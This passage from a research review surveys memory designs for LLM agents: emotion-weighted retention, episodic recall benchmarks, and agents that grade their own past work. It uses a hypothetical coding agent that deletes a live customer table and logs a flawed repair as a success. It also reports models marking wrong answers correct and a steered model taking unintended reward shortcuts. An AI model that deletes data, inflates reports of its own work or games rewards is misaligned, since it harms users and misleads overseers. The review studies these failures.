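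S = 2.76A − 0.28P + 0.44L + 1.02R

Here A is arousal, P is how unpredictable the message is to a language model, L is a model's rating of its importance, and R is how often the memory has come first in a search. A fifth term has almost no effect. If one message has a strength of 0.6, an otherwise identical message with arousal half a point higher has a strength of 1.98. After two sessions without a recall, the first message has an importance of 4% and the second 36%.

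The researchers put the measures on a common scale, then fitted the weights to messages that annotators had marked as important. They then had 17 people talk to each of three chatbots for four half-hour sessions and write questions about what the chatbot should remember. Precision is the share of the chatbot's answers that were correct, and recall is the share of all questions it answered correctly.

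| Chatbot | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 72.3% | 52.5% |
| MemoryBank | 59.1% | 33.3% |
| LUFY | 85.1% | 44.9% |

LUFY gave fewer wrong answers than the chatbot that kept everything, but also fewer correct ones. Its F1 score, which balances the two measures, was slightly lower (58.3 against 60.8).

Removing either arousal or the importance rating lowered LUFY's F1 to 51.5, and removing unpredictability lowered it to 51.7. Arousal therefore helped, but no more than the other two, despite its large weight. On average, LUFY's choices matched the annotators' 14.9% of the time, the same as those of MemoryBank, which doesn't use emotion. Random choices matched 11.2% of the time. Sumida and colleagues describe one case in which a user mentioned going to Hong Kong with friends the following month, and the model wrongly rated the message low in arousal, apparently because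 the excitement didn't show in the wording.

### PsychoAgent's two stages

Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026), in *PsychoAgent*, apply relevance and emotion one after the other instead of adding them together. Each significant event leaves two linked entries, a factual record and an interpretation of what it meant to the character. The interpretation has a salience between 0 and 1. When the character has to act, the software works as follows:

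1. It retrieves the ten factual entries most similar to the situation.
2. It finds the 30 emotional entries most similar to the situation.
3. From those 30, it keeps the ten with the highest salience.
4. It puts all twenty entries into the prompt with the character's beliefs, relationships and current emotional state.

The relevance filter in step 2 should keep an intense but unrelated memory from being chosen. Generative Agents adds scores for relevance, recency and importance, so an irrelevant entry can still rank first if it is recent and important enough. Suppose the coding agent is about to change the orders database, and the software selects the three most relevant entries and then keeps one.

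| Memory | Similarity | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed a column in the orders report | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Added an index to the orders database | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Deleted the live customer table | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| A user's furious complaint about an invoice | 0.30 | 1.0 |

In this invented example, the filter removes the complaint, and salience then selects the accident. Similarity alone would have selected the renamed column, and salience alone would have selected the complaint.

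Amanlou and colleagues tested the method on three invented conflicts. In one, a teacher named Sara finds an unpaid electricity bill and Bob, whom she lives with, tells her it's not a big deal. Each scenario had 15 factual and 36 emotional entries, ten of which the researchers marked as critical to the conflict. Sara's critical memories include a winter power cut in her childhood, and her others include forgetting a colleague's birthday. The full system retrieved an average of 9.3 of the ten critical memories. A version that chose emotional entries only by similarity retrieved 5.0, and a single search over both kinds of entry retrieved 6.7.

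The first two versions differ only in how they select emotional entries, so comparing them isolates the effect of that selection. However, the researchers had also assigned the salience values in advance, and almost all the highest values went to the critical memories. Sorting all 36 entries by salience, with no relevance filter, finds 10, 9 and 9 critical memories in the three scenarios, the same as the full system. The filter excluded only 6 of the 36 entries. The test therefore does not show whether software could assign useful salience values itself or whether the filter protects against irrelevant memories.

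Five people rated 27 responses without knowing which system had produced each one. The full system averaged 4.76 out of 5 and the others averaged 4.62 and 4.60, differences that could be due to chance. The prompt described the conflict, so even a character without the critical memories could respond sensibly.

In a separate three-day simulation, the software asked the characters to reflect on the conflict. Sara played it down, and the average salience of her negative memories fell from about 0.88 to 0.52, while Bob's hardly changed. This single example shows how an agent's reflections could lower the ranking of its unpleasant episodes.

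### Emotion as the basis of an identity

Lerma-Torres (2026), in *Human-Like Lifelong Memory*, proposes a design in which emotional memories also give the agent a stable identity. It treats the context window as working memory and keeps lasting memories in a network of linked concepts. A gateway controls what moves between them:

1. The gateway scores new information for relevance, emotional charge, urgency, novelty, trust in its source and fit with the agent's goals. One high score is enough to protect it.
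2. If something is significant enough, the model investigates it and writes a gist, a compressed summary with a valence, an arousal level, links to related concepts and a confidence value.
3. When the subject comes up again, the gateway puts the gist into the context window without a deliberate search.
4. Gists about the agent itself are relevant almost everywhere, so those with the highest weights appear constantly and act as core beliefs. They also lower the threshold for new information related to them.
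5. A gist changes only when strong contradictory evidence is in the context window at the same time. The higher its confidence, the stronger the evidence has to be.

After its accident, the coding agent might form the gist "I check the connection before changing anything", which would be useful in every database task. If it instead concluded "I am careless with live data", the gateway would favour near misses over clean runs, similar to the pull towards coherence in Conway and colleagues' model. Lerma-Torres acknowledges that a belief formed in one intense episode can resist correction.

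The paper makes eight predictions and reports no experiments. It predicts, for example, that the six separate scores will preserve emotional disclosures that a similarity search would discard. This seems likely, but the same rule could admit far too much. If each score independently passed 10% of items, together they would admit 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). Overlap between the scores would lower that figure in practice, but a designer would still have to set each threshold strictly.

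### Storing a state from inside the model

In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) stored part of a model's internal activity instead of a score for its text. The model was Gemma 3 1B, which is very small by current standards. Glover used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into features that roughly correspond to concepts, and found 310 that responded to emotional texts but not to neutral ones. For each experience, the software saved the 50 features that differed most from the average experience. When a similar situation came up, it added them back into the model's activity as an "echo".

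In one test, the model had a built-in preference for blue and had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been injured, and a safe red path. It chose the red path 20% of the time with no memory, 22% with only the echo, 52% with only a written description of what had happened, and 80% with both. Each condition had 40 valid responses.

The echo therefore seems to have made the written warning more effective. But no condition combined the warning with an unrelated echo, which might also have helped by disrupting the preference for blue. At the echo strength used, about half of the responses digressed into unrelated stories. In another test, the model continued stories set in safe or threatening places. A weaker echo helped it distinguish the two, but the written description alone worked better, and adding the echo to it did not help further.

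Glover suggests that the memory of a production outage could make a coding agent more careful before a similar change. The same mechanism could make the agent avoid all changes after one bad experience. A malicious user could create such experiences. An auditor would also find a stored pattern of activity harder to inspect than a written entry.

### ZifaMem

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZifaMem*, tested emotional memory more thoroughly than the other studies. ZifaMem is a memory system for AI companions, and several of the researchers work for the company that develops it. The software turns conversations into session summaries, episodes and a profile of the user. A session summary becomes a lasting episode if its importance is at least 0.5 or if the session had an emotional peak. Emotion also affects an episode's strength, which is part of the retrieval score:

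score = 0.35 · similarity + 0.30 · strength + 0.35 · importance

#### The gain from structured memory

The main test used 52 tasks based on real conversations between people and chatbots. A DeepSeek model scored each response from 1 to 5 for emotional intelligence, meaning whether the response recognises and takes up the emotional context of earlier messages. Across four models, the average score was 3.70 when the model read the whole conversation and 0.42 points higher with ZifaMem, a gain of 11.4% (95% interval 6.3% to 17.1%). The gains for Claude (0.64) and Qwen (0.56) were clear, while those for the other two models could have been due to chance.

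Fang and colleagues did not test the memory system without its emotional tags, so the gain can be attributed only to the system as a whole. They did compare it with other systems using Claude.

| What Claude received | Emotional intelligence (1–5) | Followed style preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 3.63 | 51.2% |
| Results of a plain search | 4.14 | 77.2% |
| Mem0 | 4.46 | 65.9% |
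| ZifaMem | 4.26 | 66.3% |

The differences in emotional intelligence between ZifaMem and the other two memory systems are too uncertain to rank the three. A plain search with no emotional score also did clearly better than using the whole conversation, so much of the gain does not require an emotional score.

#### The emotion state machine

A separate part of the system simulates the companion's own mood with three numbers for valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). Each user message shifts the mood, which then returns like a spring towards a resting point that depends on the companion's personality. The software converts the mood into a label, which it adds to the prompt. The table shows how much this changed Claude's results.

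| Task | Change with the whole conversation | Change with ZifaMem |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in persona | +8.8 points | −2.6 points |
| Following content preferences | +4.9 points | −2.0 points |
| Following style preferences | +5.7 points | +0.4 points |
| Telling fiction from reality | +2.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Emotional intelligence (1–5) | +0.08 | −0.12 |

With ZifaMem, the mood did not measurably improve results on any of the five tasks. The results rule out a gain of more than about three points for one kind of preference and five for the other. The emotional intelligence result is less precise because there were only 52 tasks. Without ZifaMem, the mood helped Claude stay in persona and follow style preferences, but it lowered Gemini's emotional intelligence score by 0.35. Fang and colleagues suggest that the structured memory already contains what the mood would add, but they did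 not test this.

The state machine also had faults. In simulated runs with moderate input, the mood was stuck at its limits 12.1% of the time, and a shortcut for calculating it after a pause gave wrong values. A better version might have more effect, so the null result applies to this design and not to every simulated mood.

Fang and colleagues also built DyAffect, which tracks the user's emotion and its direction over time. Its responses beat those based only on the current message in 17 cases and lost in 2, with no consistent winner in 19. Against responses based on a weighted average of the last three messages' emotions, they won in 12 cases and lost in 20, with no consistent winner in 28. Recent emotional history may therefore help, but a simple average was at least as good as the tracker. The judging was unreliable, since the verdict in more than a quarter of the second set of comparisons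 depended on the order of the answers.

### What each result was compared against

| Study | Emotion measured | Compared against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, role-play | Emotion in the question and the memory | Search by meaning | Mixed across models |
| Sumida and colleagues | User's arousal | Same chatbot without arousal | Better answers |
| Amanlou and colleagues | Salience assigned in advance | Search by meaning | More critical memories, no clear gain in responses |
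| Glover | Activity inside the model | Written description alone | Better choices in one task |
| Fang and colleagues, mood | Companion's simulated mood | Same memory without the mood | No measurable gain |
| Fang and colleagues, DyAffect | User's emotion over time | Average of the last three messages | No gain |

The positive results mostly come from comparisons with a system that lacked emotional information. In both experiments with null results, the comparison system already had the recent emotional history, and processing it further made no measurable difference. Glover's path test is a partial exception, because the echo helped even though the model had a written account. But the small model had trouble acting on that account, and a stronger model might not need the echo.

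The studies also measured outcomes that favour emotion to some extent: personality, conversation, and memories that people had called important or critical. None tested whether selecting memories by emotion helps an agent avoid repeating a serious mistake.

### The case for and against reading emotion from text

Human arousal is a useful signal because it responds to threats to a person's body and needs, whether or not anyone describes the event. An emotion score computed from text depends on the words someone chose. A log entry recording that a command deleted 48,000 customer rows contains no emotional language, while a user's complaint about an ugly font may contain plenty. The studies of stress hormones therefore cannot justify using the text score, and designers have to show separately that it picks out events that matter.

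One way to restore the connection is to give the agent something at stake. Ho's virtual agents had to survive, the iCub robots could run out of power, and FAtiMA's characters had goals that events could help or harm. A coding agent could appraise an event by the data lost, the hours spent on repairs and any instructions the agent broke. But the software could rank memories by these measures directly. An emotion score would add little, except perhaps a convenient way to combine several kinds of harm into one number.

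Defenders of text scores can reply that an agent doesn't need a body of its own, because it works for people who have one, and their emotional language marks what matters to them. If a customer writes in panic that the missing orders were for a hospital, her message contains information about the accident that the database log lacks. LUFY's results support this reply, since removing arousal made the chatbot worse at answering questions that users had chosen.

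Measuring significance by the user's emotion works best for companions and personal assistants. A coding agent may work for hours without a message from anyone, and an error that nobody has noticed produces no complaint. Users also differ in how strongly they express emotion. If two customers lose the same data and one writes politely while the other writes in capitals, the arousal score will be higher for the second. Anyone who learns how the score works can exaggerate to make the agent remember something.

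Another defence relies on the model's internal states. Glover cites research by Anthropic that found 171 emotion features in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Artificially strengthening the desperation feature made the model 14 times more likely to pursue rewards through unintended shortcuts, which shows that such states can affect what a model does. But a significance score would also need them to be strongest during the episodes most worth remembering, and the finding does not show this.

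An experimenter could separate the effect of wording from that of stakes by writing a calm and an upset version of each episode, and giving each version either trivial or serious consequences. If the emotion score changes with the wording but hardly with the consequences, the agent will keep an upset complaint about a font and lose a calm report of a deleted table.

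## Tests of whether agents recall episodes as people do

An agent that has kept the right episode must still recall what happened, when and where, without confusing the episode with similar ones. In *Position*, Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) name five properties that together distinguish human episodic memory from other kinds of memory, and argue that agents need all five. The last column gives their rating of plain search.

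| Property | What it requires | Plain search |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | The memory lasts, however much the agent does afterwards | Yes |
| Explicit reasoning | The agent can answer questions about the memory and reason with it | Yes |
| Single-shot learning | One exposure is enough | Unclear |
| Instance-specific content | The memory keeps the details of one occasion | Unclear |
| Context binding | The memory includes when, where and why the event happened | No |

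A context window has every property of episodic memory except long-term storage. Training new facts into a model's weights makes them last, but it usually takes many examples and doesn't preserve the episode in which the model learned them.

This rating applies to text stored with little information about its origin, and a log of an agent's own work can do better. If the software writes a dated entry for every action, a single deletion of the customer table creates a memory of that specific deletion. The log will probably lack the reason for the action unless the agent writes it down. An agent can also store something after one exposure without learning from it. The agent that Liu and colleagues tested retrieved a rule that a user had mentioned once, but did not reliably apply it.

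Pink and colleagues argue that even a well-organised external store would not be enough. They say storage costs would grow and the agent would have to forget, so it should regularly train its episodes into its weights. The cost argument is weak for text, though stronger for video. Their other argument, that training would let the agent generalise from episodes before it loses them, doesn't depend on cost.

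### Questions about an invented book

Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2025), in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, test recall with an invented book, so that no model can know the events from its training. Each chapter describes one event with a date, a place, a main character and an activity. The software draws these from fixed lists and picks some items more often, so the same person or place recurs in many chapters. A language model then writes the text. The main version has 200 chapters, about 103,000 tokens and 686 questions of four kinds:

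- **Recall from a cue:** the model might have to list everyone involved in events on a certain date.
- **Absent events:** the question concerns a person or combination that never appears, and the right answer is that there is nothing to report.
- **Latest event:** the model has to say, for example, where someone was last seen.
- **Order:** the model has to list all the dates on which someone appeared, from earliest to latest.

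A second model extracts the items from each answer and compares them with the correct ones. The main score is F1, with recall measured as the share of correct items that the answer includes. Tan, Subagdja and Tan, in *ARTEM*, write out the benchmark's precision formula:

precision = sum of the match scores / min(items listed, correct items)

If the correct answer is four places and the model lists all four plus four invented ones, ordinary precision would be 4/8, for an F1 of 0.67. Under this metric, precision is 4/4 and the answer gets a perfect score. Inventing extra items therefore lowers the score little, except on questions about absent events. Huet and colleagues themselves call the score optimistic.

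The table shows average F1 on the recall questions, by the number of events that match the cue.

| Model and memory | None | 1 | 2 | 3–5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book in the prompt | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain search | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| o1-mini, whole book in the prompt | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on the events | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

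Scores in the first column mean little by themselves, because a model that usually answers "nothing" will do well there and badly everywhere else, as o1-mini does. The trained model, which had seen only questions with exactly one matching event during training, instead invented an answer whenever no event matched.

GPT-4o's scores fell as more events matched the cue. People have the same difficulty, which psychologists call cue overload. With plain search, however, Claude's score hardly changed between one matching event and six. Questions about the latest event and about order were harder still. When at least two events matched, no model named the latest one more than 36% of the time, and none gave the complete set of events, in any order, more than 18% of the time.

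These models are much weaker than current ones, so the pattern in their scores is more informative than how high the scores are. The chapters also give explicit dates, never relative ones such as "last week", and describe events that don't cause one another and that happen to fictional characters. *EMemBench* (2026) comes closer to autobiographical memory because its questions are about an agent's own history in a game.

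### Better records of who, when and where

Later systems improved on these scores by organising the text before receiving any questions. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract each character's role, actions, place and date, and merges these into one running record. In one chapter, an unnamed man attends a conference at the Metropolitan Museum of Art and hears a talk by Carter Stewart. The chapter gives the date and place for the listener, and the system has to infer that they apply to Stewart too. When a question names Stewart, the system retrieves short summaries of what he did instead of whole chapters.

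| What GPT-4o received | F1, 200 chapters | F1, 2,000 chapters | Tokens per question, 200 chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book | 0.63 | – | 101,120 |
| Plain search | 0.77 | 0.68 | 8,771 |
| Summaries from the record | 0.85 | 0.77 | 3,587 |

The record helped most when an answer was spread over many chapters. On questions with six or more matching events, it found 82% of the correct items and plain search found 62%. These scores cannot be compared directly with those of Huet and colleagues, because GPT-4o with the whole book scored 0.53 on such questions in their test but 0.33 in this one. Rajesh and colleagues also included the questions about order and latest events, but this does not fully explain the gap. Even if GPT-4o had failed all of those questions, its average would have dropped only to 0.35.

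#### ARTEM

ARTEM also uses a model to extract the time, place, people and content of each event. It stores them in a separate network, which returns an event only if every part of the cue meets its threshold: an exact match for time, at least 0.99 for place and people, and at least 0.98 for content. If no event qualifies, the network returns nothing, which helps the system recognise absent events (0.95).

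ARTEM showed no clear advantage over Gemini 2 Pro in simple recall. It scored 0.709 overall, while Gemini 2 Pro scored 0.708 with the whole book in its prompt. ARTEM also skipped 52 of the 600 questions, nearly all because they exceeded a length limit, and most of the skipped questions had three or more matching events.

Tan and colleagues report a much larger lead for ARTEM on order, 0.585 against 0.290 for the best of the other models, but the two numbers probably measure different things. GPT-4o's score in this comparison, 0.204, seems to combine results from Huet and colleagues. They found that GPT-4o named the latest event 36% of the time and gave the complete set 10% of the time, with an order score of 0.50 for those sets. The average of 0.36 and 0.10 × 0.50 is 0.205, and the same calculation fits GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1. ARTEM's figure is an F1 score, which gives credit for part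 of a list and ignores its order. Sorting stored events by date should still help, because software can do it without error, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

#### CAST

*CAST* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) organises memory into scenes and characters, as in drama. The software groups messages into a scene if they are close in at least two of time, place and topic. It then builds a profile of each character from the scenes in which that person speaks or is mentioned. In the paper's example, Caroline says that Gina's team won first place with a piece called "Finding Freedom". When the system is later asked for the name of the piece, an ordinary search may return other remarks about Gina and dancing, while CAST favours the scene about the win.

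The table shows the share of answers that a judging model accepted. HippoRAG searches a graph of facts, and CAST uses the same kind of search alongside its scenes.

| Test | Plain search | HippoRAG | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, open questions | 56.6% | 67.8% | 81.2% |
| Huet's 20-chapter book, standard | 48.7% | 91.3% | 93.1% |
| Huet's 20-chapter book, science fiction | 59.1% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
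| Huet's 20-chapter book, news | 54.9% | 92.2% | 91.5% |

The scenes therefore added little to HippoRAG on the test designed for episodic memory. The large gain on LoCoMo may come simply from CAST storing each message with the ones just before and after it. Without these neighbours, its score on the open questions fell by 13.4 points, which is also its lead over HippoRAG. The scenes only reorder passages that the fact search has already found. The grading was also lenient, because the judge was instructed to accept any answer that touched on the right topic.

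### Where people and models differ

*S-EMBER* (2026) tested people and models on questions about first-person video. People answered 88% to 93% correctly, however long ago the relevant moment was. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 50.3% within 30 seconds of the relevant moment to 29.2% after more than eight minutes. At the longest delays, a system that kept a written log of the video retained 76% of its initial accuracy, while Qwen3-VL, which relied on its own processing, retained 40%. This supports keeping a written record, but the test covered delays of minutes and doesn't measure how people forget over months.

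Gruaz (2025) also tested whether memory models share the weaknesses of human memory. People tend to remember what is typical of a situation instead of what happened, and they combine parts of separate memories. How they remember an item also depends on how often it appeared and where it came in a list. None of the models tested resembled people in all these respects. This is not always a defect. A log that returns exact text would fail a test for human distortions, but a coding agent is better off without such distortions.

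### A correct emotion from the wrong event

Suppose a user asks the coding agent how customers reacted when it deleted their table, but the software retrieves the furious complaint about an invoice. The agent answers that the customers were furious, which may well be true, but the evidence comes from a different event. *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this event-affect decoupling ("affect" means emotion) and introduces a test, EM-TRACE, to measure it. The test separates three stages: finding the episode, recovering its emotion and expressing that emotion in an answer.

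The memory store held 8,030 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 11 emotions. A model also wrote a version of each comment that kept the facts but not the emotional language. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote one question about each of 1,103 comments, and the software had to find the comment that matched each question. Four methods searched by factual similarity, emotional similarity, their sum, or their product. A fifth searched by facts but then ignored the stored emotion label and estimated the emotion again.

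| Search method | Right episode | Right emotion | Both right | Right emotion, wrong episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 71.6% | 81.3% | 71.6% | 9.7% |
| Emotion | 4.4% | 28.7% | 4.4% | 24.2% |
| Sum | 72.2% | 82.4% | 72.2% | 10.2% |
| Product | 72.1% | 82.1% | 72.1% | 10.1% |
| Facts, then a new estimate of the emotion | 71.6% | 63.7% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

With the emotion search, 267 of the 316 correct emotions came from the wrong episode, which is unsurprising because thousands of memories share 11 emotion labels. But the problem also occurs with a good search. When the software searched by facts, it picked the wrong episode 313 times, and in 107 of those cases the emotion was still right. A test that checked only emotions would have scored this system at 81.3%, almost ten points above how often it found the right episode. Adding emotional similarity to the fact search found only about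 six more episodes, a difference that could be due to chance.

The second stage of the fifth method re-estimated the emotion labels, which made 207 correct labels wrong and corrected only 13. A designer can avoid this loss by keeping the original label with the episode, as the other four methods do. When those methods find the right episode, they always assign it the right emotion.

In the third stage, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the answers. The researchers gave it only the facts, named the emotion in the prompt, or changed the model's internal activity, either by adding a pattern associated with the emotion (steering) or by adjusting selected neurons. A classifier judged which emotion the answer expressed. "Support" in the table is another model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the answer was to imply the original comment. The last two columns show how the share of correct emotions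 changed when the researchers supplied the correct emotion or the correct event. All figures are averages over the five search methods.

| Control of emotion | Right emotion expressed | Support | Change with correct emotion | Change with correct event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 0.353 | – | – |
| Named in the prompt | 29.4% | 0.382 | +3.4 points | +0.5 points |
| Steering | 40.1% | 0.349 | +7.8 points | −0.8 points |
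| Selected neurons | 28.8% | 0.372 | +2.1 points | +1.0 points |

Supplying the correct event hardly affected the emotion but raised support by about 0.03 with each method. How emotional an answer sounds is therefore a poor guide to whether it rests on the right memory. The clearest example combined steering with the correct emotion and searching by emotion. This search almost always found the wrong episode, and among the search methods used with this kind of steering, it produced the most accurate emotions (50.1%) but the least support (0.307).

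The memories were strangers' comments with one emotion each, not an agent's own history, and the software that represented and judged emotions was trained on the same dataset. Xie and colleagues didn't test people, so the results don't show whether people make this mistake less often. These limits don't affect the main point, because it requires only that several episodes in a store share an emotion.

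### Comparing people and agents

The table grades how closely agents resemble people in seven functions of memory. They resemble each other in mechanism if they use a similar process, and in outcome if different processes produce similar results. Where neither holds, people and agents share only the function's name.

| Function | People | Agents | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Goals and stress hormones affect which memories last | A formula or model scores text | Outcome, and only roughly |
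| Binding to context | The brain links the parts of an event, so one can bring back the others | An entry holds time, place and people, and any of them can serve as a cue | Outcome |
| Reconstruction at recall | People rebuild an event from fragments and general knowledge | Most stores return exact text, though the model may embellish it; MemoWM predicts the missing parts | Mechanism in MemoWM, outcome elsewhere |
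| Change through retelling | Retelling can alter a memory | Text changes only if the software rewrites it, which can introduce errors | Outcome |
| Forgetting | Access declines quickly, then slowly | Entries lose rank by a formula, or the software deletes them | Outcome for ranking, name only for deletion |
| Re-experiencing | People often relive the event | The model reads a description | Name only |
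| A self that owns the memories | People recall events as part of their own past | A name, profile or prompt marks entries as the agent's own | Outcome on a functional definition, otherwise name only |

*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a closer parallel, comparing a searchable store with the hippocampus because both take in new information quickly and provide an index to it. At that level of description, binding could count as a shared mechanism. This report grades it lower because a database lookup has little in common with the way brain cells restore a pattern of activity. A long context window also works differently from human recall. *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory* (Pink, Saxena and Toneva, 2025) explains that a standard language model attends to all of its input in parallel.

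Agents come closest to human recall when they reconstruct episodes. *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* describes recall as running an internal simulation from a few stored details, which is roughly how MemoWM's world model works.

### Ownership and re-experiencing

Tulving's later definition makes re-experiencing essential. Klein (2013) reaches a similar conclusion in *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations*. He argues that the features people think are unique to episodic memory also occur in semantic memory, so the stored content cannot be what makes a recollection episodic. In his account, other systems make it episodic at retrieval by supplying ownership, a self, a sense of subjective time, and agency, each of which he considers necessary. If he is right, adding more dates and places to an agent's log brings it no closer to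 episodic recollection.

Defenders of a functional definition reply that episodic memory, reference to the self and the feeling of reliving can occur separately even in people. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* points out that much knowledge about oneself is not episodic, and argues that neither reference to the self nor the feeling of reliving belongs only to episodic content. *Memory and Consciousness* argues that people can access episodic memory without consciously retrieving it. Researchers who study animals already use a functional test. *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior* describes a simulated animal that can search its memory by what happened, where or when, and behaves differently depending on which of these it uses. The term "episodic-like" leaves open whether the simulated animal experiences anything.

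Human cases like those De Brigard cites do not show that a system with no awareness at all could remember in Tulving's sense, because the people in them were conscious. A functional definition is enough to test whether an agent reports its accident accurately and works more carefully afterwards, but none of the recall tests above measures whether it remembers the accident as a person would.

Ownership is easier to test than re-experiencing because part of it can show up in behaviour. In Yoshizawa and Kanai's reassignment test, ownership would make a difference to the coding agent's behaviour if the agent offered to repair the deleted table only when the record was under its own name. Klein could accept that result and still deny that the agent recollects anything, since he holds that recollection also requires a sense of subjective time.

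## Theory and experiments on agents that grade their own past

Suppose the coding agent restores the deleted customer table from a backup, confirms that the table is there and records the repair as a success. The backup was a day old, so that day's new customers are missing, but the agent doesn't know this. The next time it repairs a table, it retrieves the episode, sees that the repair was recorded as a success and repeats the method.

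Many agents learn by grading their own past work. After each task, a model grades how well it went, and the software stores this self-grade with the episode. The agent then imitates episodes with high grades and avoids the methods used in those with low grades. On a benchmark, the software can check the result against a known answer, but in ordinary use there usually isn't one, so the self-grade acts as a reward. It encourages whatever the grader rates highly, even though the model's weights never change.

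### The Echo Gap

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, work out what happens when these grades are too high. Each episode has a stored grade r and a true usefulness U, which is 1 for a correct episode and 0 for a wrong one. The bias is

b = r − U

If the coding agent gives its faulty repair a grade of 0.8, the bias is 0.8. The Echo Gap exists when two conditions hold:

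E[b | U = 0] > 0

Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0

Here n is the number of times a memory influences a later task. The first condition is that wrong memories have, on average, too high a grade. With grades between 0 and 1 this almost always holds, since any grade above 0 is too high for a wrong memory, so the size of the bias matters more than its existence. The second condition, which turns a grading error into a loop, is that the agent reuses the most overrated wrong memories more than the others.

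To measure the bias, Asadolahi and colleagues had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The procedure for checking the answers varied, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

#### More frequent retrieval

A high grade can make the software retrieve a memory more often. Suppose it picks memories with a probability proportional to e^(grade/T), where a lower T favours high grades more strongly. The store holds W wrong and R right memories, and every right one has a grade of 1. If the wrong memories have a grade of b instead of 0, their share of retrievals grows by a factor of

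A = e^(b/T) · (W + R·e^(1/T)) / (W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T))

Take 10 wrong and 90 right memories, with b = 0.8 and T = 0.5:

1. Each right memory has a weight of e² = 7.39, which makes 665 for all 90.
2. With honest grades, each wrong memory has a weight of 1. Together they make up 10 out of 675, or 1.5% of retrievals.
3. With inflated grades, each wrong memory has a weight of e^1.6 = 4.95. Together they make up 49.5 out of 714.5, or 6.9%.
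4. The wrong memories therefore have about 4.7 times their honest influence.

A random choice would pick a wrong memory 10% of the time, so even the inflated grades are better than none, though they lose most of the benefit of honest ones. In this formula, the share of chosen memories that are wrong reaches 10% only at b = 1, when the grades no longer separate right from wrong. A real store could do worse if the grader preferred some wrong episodes to right ones, which the formula does not allow for.

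#### More trust

Many agents search by similarity alone, so grades do not affect which memories they retrieve. But the software may show the grade next to the memory, and the model may rely more on episodes marked as successes. If it gives them three times the weight of episodes marked as failures, marking a failure as a success triples its influence. When grades affect both retrieval and weight, the factors multiply, and the wrongly marked memories in the example would have 14 times the influence they would have if graded correctly.

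### Why a stronger judge may not help

If the coding agent approved its repair because the table was back and full of rows, a stronger model that checks the grade by reading the same log may approve the repair for the same reason.

Suppose the software moves every stored grade a fraction α of the way towards the judge's score. The judge's own error has one part that repeats the original bias, βb, and an unrelated part, η. After the correction, the variance of the bias is

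Var(b′) = (1 − α(1 − β))² · Var(b) + α² · Var(η)

The variance matters because grades that are all too high by the same amount still rank the memories correctly. At β = 1 the judge has the same bias, so the correction only adds noise. If Var(b) is 1 and Var(η) is 0.5, the best choice of α removes 67% of the variance at β = 0, 15% at β = 0.7 and none at β = 1. A fixed rule that lowers all high grades doesn't help either, since a right and a wrong memory with equal grades still have equal grades after it is applied.

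Asadolahi and colleagues tried several judges on 300 of Claude Haiku's answers. Before any correction, the stored grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

| Judge | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the original bias | Grades' correlation with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
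| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of these three | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A checker that looks up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The stronger models tracked the truth better, but they also shared more of Claude's mistakes than the weakest one did. Averaging the three didn't remove the errors they shared. Even when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same problem in a larger panel, where nine models gave about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

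The factual questions were very hard. Only 15 of the 144 answers that Claude had marked as correct were right. A model that doesn't know an obscure fact can't do much by thinking about it again, so it makes sense that looking it up worked better. A stronger judge may be more useful in a field where it knows things the agent doesn't, and Asadolahi and colleagues do not claim that such judges always fail.

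### LUCID and the text-to-SQL experiment

Asadolahi and colleagues propose a correction, LUCID, that uses evidence from outside the model. They tested it on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing SQL database queries. For each question, the software retrieved the four most similar past episodes and showed the agent their grades. The same model planned the query, wrote it and graded the result. Grades did not affect which episodes were retrieved, so they could influence the agent only by changing how much it trusted them.

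LUCID runs each query and flags the episode if it finds one of three signs of trouble:

- The query fails, takes too long or gives different results when run twice.
- The result is empty, although the question expects an answer.
- The query filters on a name or other text that isn't in the question, which suggests that the model copied it from an old episode.

The software then lowers the stored grade from 1 to 0. It doesn't change the episode's text or make extra model calls. LUCID doesn't need a correct answer, but it needs a database to run the query on. A coding agent could use a compiler and tests in the same way, and a research agent could check whether a cited page exists and supports the claim.

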